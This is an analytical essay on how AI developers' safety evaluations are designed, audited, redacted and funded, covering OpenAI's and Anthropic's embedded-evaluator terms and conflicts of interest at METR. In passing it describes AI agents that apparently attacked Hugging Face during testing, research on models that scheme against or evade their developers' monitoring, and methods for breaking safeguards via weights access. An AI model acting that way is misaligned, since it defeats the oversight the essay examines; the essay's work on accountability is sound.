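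Regulators' access to data is a stronger safeguard. The FDA can compare a company's analysis with the original plan, and it usually receives data on individual patients so that its own statisticians can repeat the calculations. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* points out that this gives companies less room to distort results than journals do. But this access mainly protects the FDA's own decision. Doctors who rely on journals benefit only if someone publishes the FDA's findings and the doctors read them.

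Some journals have tried to remove the incentive by deciding whether to publish a study based on a review of its plan, before anyone knows the results. More than 300 journals offered this system, called Registered Reports, by late 2021, but few of the leading medical journals had adopted it.

### The same choices in AI evaluation

An AI evaluator first chooses which tests to run and which models to compare. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Only eight of the reports reran all the compared models under the same conditions. Another 22 copied some or all of the scores from elsewhere, so a difference in scores could come from the test conditions rather than the models. Eight of the 40 reports included a third-party evaluation.

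AI research also has unfair comparisons, like those in drug trials that give the competitor drug at the wrong dose. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate seven papers that claimed to improve models' reasoning with a particular training method. The papers had given the original models much lower scores than earlier reports had, which made the improvement look larger. Researchers also sometimes change the design, metric or threshold after an evaluation. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) reports such changes in at least seven of 27 papers that evaluated one specialised type of model.

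It isn't clear how much this distorts developers' claims about general ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' results on tests that developers had probably optimised for with their results on other tests. The models did slightly better on the first group, but the difference was not statistically significant. A developer may therefore gain little by advertising only its best scores, at least when outsiders can run the same tests.

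Unlike the sponsors of these tests and of most drug trials, an AI developer usually wants a safety test to find nothing. A careless test makes that result more likely, whereas a careless drug trial can hurt the company by hiding a drug's benefit. The closest medical parallel is a trial of side effects, and the Cochrane review had very little evidence on those, so we can't use the antidepressant figures to estimate how often developers understate a danger.

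Evaluators must also decide how much effort to put into elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's abilities. They can give the model better instructions, software tools, more attempts or extra training. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of independent attempts. An evaluator who allows one attempt will probably record a failure, but one who allows 50 has a 92% chance of seeing at least one success. Like the dose in a drug trial, the number of attempts can decide the result even if the evaluator records everything honestly.

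Readers often can't judge how hard the evaluator tried. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, notes that some reports claim a model beats the average human without clearly saying how expert those humans were. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' recent reports with the standard and found large differences between companies. Many reports gave some basic information about elicitation, but more detail may be needed to tell whether the results came close to the model's real ability. Some omissions are reasonable because details of a biological test could help someone misuse a model. The paper suggests that developers could give the full details to an independent third party in such cases.

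Results also depend on which version of the model the evaluator tests. A test before the developer adds safeguards, or mitigations, shows what an attacker might get by stealing the model or breaking its safeguards, while a later test shows what an ordinary user can get. A model that contains the knowledge needed to make a weapon could score zero on the later test because it refuses to answer. In March 2025, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues reported in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that leading companies rarely tested both versions, though some may have improved since then.

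### What developers leave out of their reports

The last choice is what to publish. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued at a model's release with 248 sources that appeared afterward, most of them from third parties. They scored how well each covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They also asked developers in interviews how they decide what to report.

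Developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously, but they couldn't fill every gap, because only a developer has reliable information about matters such as where its training data came from or what its moderators experience. In the interviews, developers said such disclosures were a low priority unless they helped customers adopt the product or were necessary for compliance.

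This is good evidence that commercial usefulness affects what developers report. It is weaker evidence that they hide bad results, since a developer that reports nothing about bias may never have tested for it. The comparison of rigour is also somewhat unfair to developers, because Reuel and colleagues included third-party papers only if they had passed peer review but counted developers' blog posts and press releases. They left out joint evaluations with groups such as METR and Britain's AI Security Institute because those cover other risks, so the findings may not apply to biosecurity or loss of control. The paper discloses that some of its many co-authors had worked on models or evaluations in the sample.

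Nobody can yet repeat Turner's study for AI, because there is no equivalent of the FDA's files. An equivalent would record every safety test a developer planned or ran, including unreported ones. Without such a record, outsiders can see that a report lacks a test but can't tell whether the developer ran it and disliked the result. Outside evaluators can fill part of the gap by publishing their own results, but some contracts let the developer remove material first. Brundage and colleagues also note that, by some analyses, public reporting of third-party audits has worsened.

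### Where drug trials are a poor guide

A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but a developer may change a model or its safeguards every week, so a result can be out of date before it is published. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that a publication date is not enough to identify what evaluators tested. A useful record would give the exact version, the date of access and the settings, describe the safeguards as far as outsiders can observe them, and say whether the result held after an update.

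Registration is also easier to evade in AI than in medicine. A company can hardly run a trial with hundreds of patients in secret, because it needs hospitals and months of work. An AI developer can run many tests privately in an afternoon, then register and rerun the one that gives the result it wants. Developers can do much the same on public leaderboards by privately testing several versions of a model first. Registration would therefore work best if the outside evaluator chose and registered the tests, or if an auditor could inspect the developer's records of all its tests.

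A fixed plan can also be too narrow, because the most worrying behaviour may be something nobody thought to test for. An evaluator who notices such behaviour needs to be free to investigate it. Medical researchers report unplanned findings separately from the main outcome, and AI evaluators could do the same. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that developers publicly register examples of evidence that would show a substantially higher risk than they expected. Such a commitment would still be useful after the model changed, and it would make it harder for a developer to explain away a bad result.

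AI tests are also easier to repeat than drug trials. Repeating a large trial takes years, millions of dollars and new patients. An auditor with access to the tested version of an AI system can rerun many tests within days, or try harder to bring out an ability that the developer said was missing. This would check the developer's choices as well as its calculations. Rules that require only fuller reports don't provide that check, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for AI test results, warns that developers may present a complete form as proof of good testing.

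## What auditors may see and publish

An auditor needs the version of the model that the developer tested to rerun the developer's tests, and needs the developer's own records to find unreported ones. What an audit can establish, and how much of it the public learns, therefore depends on what the developer lets the auditor see and publish. In the second half of 2026, evaluators negotiated over access and publication with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the two companies offered very different terms.

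### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the best-known argument for deep access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send prompts to a model and read its answers. White-box access includes the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves. "Outside-the-box" access, the paper's term, covers information about how the developer made and tested the model, such as training data, code and internal test results.

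Developers can also grant access in smaller steps:

| What the auditor gets | What it can help establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | How the model and its safeguards respond to the prompts the auditor tries | What the model can do without safeguards, and what the developer runs internally |
| Versions without safeguards, or saved during training (checkpoints) | What someone who broke the safeguards would get, and when a behaviour first appeared | Why the behaviour appeared |
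| The model's unedited written reasoning (raw chain of thought) | Whether the model wrote about cheating, or about being in a test | Any reasoning the model didn't write down |
| The weights | Whether a little more training brings out a hidden ability | Whether the developer knew about the ability |
| Training and test records | Whether the developer trained the model for the test, or left out bad results | Anything nobody recorded |
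| Conversations with staff | How people made decisions, and which records to look for | Whether the staff are right |

If a model refuses to write malicious code, an auditor with access only to the public product learns just that it refused the prompts she tried. With access to the weights, she can train it on examples of compliance and see how good its malicious code is. The developer's test records might show that the developer had already done this and got a worrying result. A staff member might tell her that someone objected to the release and was overruled.

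Casper and colleagues argue that when auditors can only prompt a model, their failure to find a fault is weak evidence that it has none. An auditor with access to the model's weights can calculate how small changes to a prompt would alter the answer, and use those calculations to search for a prompt that breaks the safeguards. Without the weights, she has to rely much more on trial and error.

But even with the weights, researchers can still interpret only part of what happens inside a large model. For some questions, training records are more useful. John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies whether models resist being shut down, gives an example in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. If a model does well on a test of shutdown resistance, an evaluator needs the training data and test logs to know whether the developer trained it for that test.

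Developers object that deep access could leak trade secrets or even the model itself. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can test the weights without being able to copy them, for example through a restricted interface or on the developer's premises. They add that contracts can deter leaks. The worry is still reasonable. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

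### What counts as enough access

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of the developer's information on trust. At higher levels, they look at more of the company, see more non-public information and rely less on the developer's word. Level 4 is continuous verification that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

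The upper levels are difficult in large part because the developer might deceive the auditor. An auditor can check all the test results a developer gives her, but she needs another source to find out whether the developer left any out. A log of every computing job might show the missing tests, if the developer can't edit the log.

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation, covering the evaluator's independence, its access and its transparency about how it worked. It doesn't grade the result. An evaluation could meet every condition and still support little confidence, because a few weeks with a few models can't show whether a company keeps its safety promises. The standard is most useful for comparing evaluations. If two evaluators answer the same questions about their working conditions, readers can see which one worked under tighter restrictions.

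Neither scheme settles what evaluators who work inside a developer should be able to see. When Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture in September 2026, it acknowledged that there were no standards for embedded evaluators' access or reporting (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). METR proposed its own conditions on 14 October. According to Reuters, it wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

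### Asking for documents and looking for them

Before 2026, outside evaluators mostly worked with what a developer chose to send them. For example, OpenAI arranged for outside teams to test GPT-5 for abilities such as hacking, deception and working alone on long tasks.

When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report in 2025, it received a model, existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also drew on raw chains of thought from four developers' internal models. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which non-public information could appear in the public version.

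Evaluators who work inside a company and have access to its systems can come across documents they would not have known to request. In describing its Accenture partnership, Anthropic said that embedded evaluators could watch models develop during training, follow the decisions behind them and identify the company's blind spots.

METR and Redwood Research tried a limited form of this at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher to examine the company's internal monitoring of its agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that could not leave the building.

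OpenAI received a 61-page report on the exercise, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose independently that it had done so. A reader of the summary alone therefore had no reliable way to tell whether OpenAI had removed something important. The evaluators said they expected greater transparency in future.

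### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

The outsiders who investigated the attack on Hugging Face with METR had access to internal records but little time to study them. OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examine its records of the incident. Mother Jones reports that they had only two days on site at first. OpenAI invited them back twice, which brought the total to six days, or at most 18 working days between the three of them.

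Three people could not read all the material. Their report said they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis "to AI agents", which had much worse judgement and were much less reliable than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote in August that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". He also said the team lacked good ways to understand what a large group of AI agents was doing and why.

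If an AI agent flags a message in which OpenAI's agents discuss the attack, a researcher can check it by reading it, but if the AI agent overlooks a message, people may never find out. The investigation is therefore better evidence for what it found than for the absence of anything else.

The investigation was still valuable. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigators, credited them with revealing the scale of the incident. A longer stay would probably have helped, but evaluators also need enough people to handle the volume of messages, and tools whose error rates they know. Researchers could, for example, estimate how many important messages the AI agents had missed by reading a random sample of those the agents had dismissed.

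### The dismissals at OpenAI

Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety, lost their jobs a few weeks after the investigators published their report.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details or other reason and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

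Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep that reasoning open to monitoring. He wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three researchers wrote in their open letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

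OpenAI maintained that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information, and said on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and said that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations. It gave no further details because it generally keeps employment matters private. The full statement is in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

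Outsiders can't tell which account is right because OpenAI hasn't said what the further breach was, and the researchers have an interest in their own version. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, notes that all three had recently expressed alarm in public. That fits their explanation, but it also shows that OpenAI had tolerated some open criticism. Korbak had written that he was glad he was allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what the company did. Both accounts could also be partly true if someone shared more than the rules permitted because the investigation seemed to require it.

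Whoever is right, clear written rules on what staff can share with evaluators would make such disputes less likely and easier to judge. They would also reassure employees who might otherwise say very little.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's negotiations with evaluators were also difficult. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For instance, a description of how a developer uses AI to speed up its research would interest both competitors and people who worry about the speed of that research.

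Anthropic then became more open, according to a person familiar with the talks. On 15 October, it announced three tiers of access. Dashes in the table mark unclear terms.

| | Top tier (METR) | Middle tier | Bottom tier (SecureBio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Wider than the bottom tier | Narrow questions, such as one chapter of a risk report |
| Staff contact | Employees can share information as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, with some exceptions | – | – |
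| Who approves evaluators | Anthropic chooses the organisation | Anthropic chooses the organisation | Anthropic chooses the organisation |
| Payment | None | – | – |
| Publication | No approval needed | No approval needed | Anthropic must approve |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Allowed | Part of the approval |
| Unreleased models | Presumably, through internal systems | – | – |
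| Dispute route | METR can publicly criticise a redaction without revealing what it hid | Evaluator can publicly criticise a redaction | – |

The six METR employees have access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models, meaning the design of their neural networks. Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because METR also works with its competitors. According to Clubic, Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when there is good reason to, after internal approval. The six work separately from the rest of METR, and even colleagues on other projects with Anthropic can't see their work.

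SecureBio has much less freedom. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic can stop it from publishing its review. Stricter control is easier to justify for this subject than for most, because a careless review could help someone make a weapon. But Anthropic could prevent that with a right to remove dangerous details, without a right to block the whole review. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the review.

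The top tier meets much of what METR had proposed the day before the announcement. Its main weakness is that it depends on Anthropic's agreement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the purpose as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. If the evaluators found something embarrassing, Anthropic would have a reason to want them to understand less, and no law yet requires it to keep them.

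### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive or scheme against their users and developers, and Goodfire specialises in interpreting what happens inside models. Dashes again mark unclear terms.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
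| Scope | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a second assessment of its monitoring | Analysing models' internals to monitor and debug training |
| Length | Four months, six people | Six weeks | – | – |
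| Staff contact | Employees OpenAI authorises, though Apollo can suggest names | Researchers OpenAI approves | – | Works mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers |
| Who approves evaluators | – | OpenAI | – | – |
| Payment | – | None, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment | None, under METR's general policy | – |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
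| Unreleased models | Selected models and checkpoints | At least one, but Transluce can't publish the results | Checkpoints from the chosen run | Models in training |
| Dispute route | – | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee | – | – |

METR's assessment covers reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run.

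Apollo will examine four claims: that training didn't give models a reason to subvert their controls, that strong tests don't bring out such subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI will give Apollo relevant code and data, records of training runs with the models' reasoning and rewards, and the ability to question checkpoints. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to withhold anything simply because it looks bad.

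That promise is hard to enforce. Evidence that a training method encourages deception is unfavourable to OpenAI but also reveals the method, so OpenAI could honestly call it confidential. Apollo could say that a redaction had affected its conclusions, but readers couldn't judge whether the redaction was necessary.

Six people working for four months will give Apollo roughly 500 working days, compared with at most 18 on site for the Hugging Face investigation. Apollo will have far more time to read the evidence itself, but on a narrower set of questions. It plans two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess.

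Transluce's contract has the clearest process for resolving disputes. If OpenAI's executives don't resolve a disagreement, Transluce can take it to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, so people other than management will see the complete findings, though the committee is still part of OpenAI's own oversight.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious restriction. Transluce can test at least one such model, but its public report will cover only released ones. An internal model may be more capable than anything the public can use, and models can do harm during testing, which is when the attack on Hugging Face happened. If Transluce found a serious fault only in the internal model, it would report the fault to the committee but not to the public.

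### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

The November terms don't meet Sam Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's employee-like access. Transluce says its access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access".

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed really able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* also reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

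This rule would discourage the employees an auditor most needs to hear from. Someone who thinks a manager ignored a warning can't tell Apollo privately. Even when an approved employee tells Apollo about such a warning, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

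There is a case for requiring confirmation, because employees can be mistaken or repeat a rumour, and a published error would damage both sides. Auditors in other fields also look for documents to support what people tell them, but the evaluator could do this itself. Letting the company confirm or decline shows it what its employees have said before publication, and may give it a good idea of who said it. This is a particular problem so soon after the October dismissals.

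Korbak thinks Altman's promise was "just an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to quietly abandon. He argues that embedded auditing can't achieve its aims if OpenAI in effect hires auditors for a specific job. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. It also found a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October. For the October version, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

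OpenAI replies that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can use a process to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said OpenAI was giving them "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models, the ones that matter most for assessing its safety claims.

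OpenAI also links the programme to the White House document it signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The document asks only for an outside auditor or evaluator, much less than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI plausibly met that commitment but not Altman's. He also welcomes the programme, because OpenAI chose credible partners and let them investigate important questions without being forced to.

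Narrow questions can produce better audits than open-ended ones. Apollo's four claims are specific enough for evidence to contradict them. But OpenAI helped choose what the assessors examine, as a drug company does when it chooses the comparison in a trial. An auditor with wider access could choose a different question after seeing the records. The terms of Transluce's follow-up, planned for early 2027, should help show whether the November programme was a first step or a retreat.

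### What remains after redaction

Transluce's work was not due to start until December, so OpenAI's new programme had little to report by the end of November. METR had already published several reviews of Anthropic. One, published on 20 October, covered misalignment in high-stakes settings. On 5 November, METR published two more: a review of a section in the August risk report and its own assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

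METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a summary of the redactions. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

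Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from this assessment, which is much broader than the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. It isn't clear whether the six embedded employees wrote the assessment or whether the October terms applied to it. If the terms did apply, the categories were not narrow in practice. If they didn't, an evaluator may have employee-like access under one contract and weaker publication rights under another, and readers need to check which contract covered the report they are reading.

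Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. Details of how a company uses AI to speed up its research could help its competitors do the same, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. But the redactions make it harder for outsiders to disagree, because they can't weigh the removed evidence themselves. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain, so other experts might have weighed it differently.

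A redaction right also changes what a clean report means. In the earlier illustration, the independent expert found 80% of serious faults and reported 95% of those. If the developer can remove findings before publication, there is another step:

P(readers learn of a fault) = P(the evaluator finds it) × P(the evaluator reports it) × P(the finding survives redaction)

If a quarter of the reported faults are removed before publication, the chance that readers learn of a fault falls from 0.76 to 0.57. If one model in five has a serious fault, the chance that a model with an apparently clean report has one rises from about 6% to about 10%. These figures are illustrative. In METR's case, readers mostly lost evidence, because METR could publish its main conclusions.

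The right to disclose redactions prevents much of this harm. If the evaluator can say that something important is missing, readers won't mistake a censored report for a complete one. METR and Redwood lacked this right in the summer pilot at OpenAI. METR had it for the November assessment of Anthropic, and Apollo and Transluce have versions of it in their contracts with OpenAI. The right does developers little harm, because evaluators can use it without revealing any secrets.

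Readers still have to trust the evaluator's judgement about evidence they can't see. A second independent reviewer could reduce their reliance on that judgement. For example, a government institute with suitable security could read the unredacted report and say publicly whether the evidence supports its conclusions.

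## Shares, donors, careers and friendships

Readers have more reason to trust an evaluator that, like METR, charges the developer nothing. But evaluators who take no fee may still own shares in the developer, depend on donors who own some, hope to work there, or have close friends on its staff.

### Shares kept from an earlier job

Developers pay their staff partly in shares, and many evaluators used to work for developers. Suppose an evaluator still owns $2 million of shares in her old employer and finds a fault that would delay a release and lower the company's value by 5%. Reporting it would cost her $100,000. That loss could discourage her from reporting the fault even if nobody threatens her, and readers of her evaluation may not know that she owns the shares.

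The money gives her a reason not to report the fault, and having worked at the company could make her less likely to find it. In Moore and colleagues' experiments, people's private valuations shifted towards the side they worked for, regardless of how they were paid. A former employee who still thinks of the company as "us" may accept an explanation that a stranger would check. An evaluator who owns shares in a competitor gains from an unfavourable report, so the concern is that she will report a fault that doesn't exist.

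A company can also use shares to control what former employees say. Vox reported in May 2024 that people leaving OpenAI had to promise not to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. Sam Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it would release former employees from the promise. An evaluator bound by such a promise could be afraid to publish the faults they find.

### The next job

An evaluator who wants to work for a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Credit rating agencies offer some evidence on how much this matters, because their analysts often leave to work for companies they have rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies, so that a real improvement in a company's finances would show up in both. It found that analysts inflated their future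 employers' ratings before changing jobs. They did not inflate their ratings of other companies, so general leniency doesn't explain the result.

The hope of a better job can also make people work harder. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) found that credit rating analysts who left for investment banks had on average been more accurate than their colleagues. An AI evaluator could impress a developer by finding a fault that the developer's own staff had missed. The risk of bias is probably greatest when she is assessing a company she already hopes to join.

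Evaluators try to make their jobs attractive enough to keep staff. METR advertises base salaries competitive with those of top AI companies, and Transluce says it regularly competes with these companies for hires and wins. But base salaries don't include shares, which can be worth far more than the salary if the company grows.

A whole organisation can face the same temptation. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of its four outside assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own, which is some evidence that it isn't seeking a sale to OpenAI. Still, if a developer might bid again, an evaluator's founders and investors could gain much more from the developer's goodwill than from any assessment fee.

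### Friends in a small field

The world has only a few dozen evaluation organisations, so the same people keep meeting. Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the attack on Hugging Face for Redwood Research alongside two METR employees, is now on METR's staff list. Some evaluators also know the developers' safety researchers well, because they used to work together or share an office building.

Friendship can make an evaluator too ready to believe a reassuring explanation and reluctant to publish a finding that would embarrass a friend or put his job at risk. But a friend inside the company may also tell her which records to ask for, so she may find more than a stranger would. These effects are hard to measure. In Moore and colleagues' experiments, a few minutes of getting acquainted made no difference to people's valuations, but this is weak evidence about friendships that have lasted for years.

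American accounting rules bar auditors and their spouses from owning any shares in a company the auditor audits. The rules also cover the auditor's supervisors. They don't list forbidden friendships, but in 2016 the accounting firm EY agreed to pay $9.3 million to settle SEC charges that two of its audit partners had become too close to people at their clients. One had a close friendship with a client's finance chief, and the other had a romantic relationship with a client's chief accountant.

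METR has detailed rules on what its staff may say outside work. It gives unreleased models animal codenames, and new employees practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. It also tells staff not to base comments about developers on non-public information. These rules protect developers' secrets when evaluators talk to friends at other companies, but they do little to reduce the risk that a friendship makes an evaluator's verdict more lenient.

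### The dispute over METR

In his September essay, Amodei named METR as an example of an outside team that could work inside a developer. Critics objected within days. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reported that METR's staff included former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Several of METR's main funders had links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risk.

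The most widely read accusation came from Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack. He claimed that METR depends on the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic. According to Bass, Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund his foundation, Good Ventures, and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and both support METR. Bass called for a congressional investigation. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* described his post, which had nearly 5 million views, but did not check whether the claim was true.

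Bass is right only if three things are true, each with weaker evidence than the last: a foundation owns the shares, its money reaches METR, and METR is willing to go easy on Anthropic to protect that money.

Moskovitz confirmed the holding when he replied, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." Forbes estimated the stake at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, according to Protos, which would be worth up to $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation of $965 billion. His reply answers the charge that he profits personally, but the foundation still has a financial interest in Anthropic. If the company lost a tenth of its value, the foundation could have about $770 million less to give away.

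Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, replied that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. Coefficient Giving is legally separate from Good Ventures, but Good Ventures is its founding partner. Berger's reply clarifies who owns the shares, but their value could still affect how much Coefficient Giving can distribute.

It is less clear how much of this money reaches METR. The supporters METR names on its website don't include Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, although the list ends with "many others". Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, describes two indirect routes. Open Philanthropy funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and METR recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at RAND, a research organisation. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the RAND money to end up at METR,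 but admits that this can't be proved. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million that METR announced in August, the remaining $61 million is still more than four times what METR raised in all of 2024.

Some of METR's other donors have more direct links to Anthropic. In 2025, METR received $548,000 from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also invested in that round, and METR lists his foundation, Schmidt Sciences, among its supporters. The 2021 investments don't show what stake either man has in Anthropic now, and Tallinn's grant was small compared with METR's recent fundraising.

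Protos's report of Bass's claim includes no example of a donor trying to change one of METR's findings. METR could still avoid upsetting donors without being asked. But it would have to believe that its donors care more about the value of their shares than about honest evaluation, even though many of them donate because they worry about AI.

METR says in its conflict policy, which Protos quotes, that it has never received payment for assessments that identify a company and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". Together with METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees, this answers the accusation that Anthropic pays METR. It doesn't fully answer the accusation about donors, because someone who invests in a developer but works elsewhere can still donate.

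### Gyges's critique

Gyges argues more broadly that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, starting from METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also said it was working from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that METR's staff would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the standards for accountants, and that the ties of METR's managers matter too because managers control evaluators' careers. Gyges also points out that Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

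METR's disclosure is good evidence that social ties exist, but it doesn't show how many people have them or whether those people assess their friends' employers. Karnofsky's position links Anthropic directly with Coefficient Giving but only indirectly with METR. Gyges may be right that METR would fail an accountant's test, but the public evidence isn't detailed enough to show it. The essay sensibly suggests settling the question by having METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the results.

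Gyges's other objections don't depend on personal ties between METR and Anthropic. Anthropic has thousands of employees, while METR has told the press it has about 35. METR also accepts free tokens, which Gyges considers equivalent to money. And although Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, the supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can ask METR to leave.

Gyges is right to criticize the comparison with bank supervisors, which is the weakest part of Amodei's proposal. METR used to describe its role more modestly, saying it had not intended to claim that it was "providing meaningful oversight or accountability". Its work inside Anthropic is much closer to oversight than its early tests were, so it now needs stricter rules on conflicts of interest.

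### What METR's reviews suggest

Bass also described METR's reviews of Anthropic as curiously positive. Some have been fairly favourable. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written in March, METR thought Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly and suggested more analysis in some places. But two months later, METR sharply criticised another part of Anthropic's reporting.

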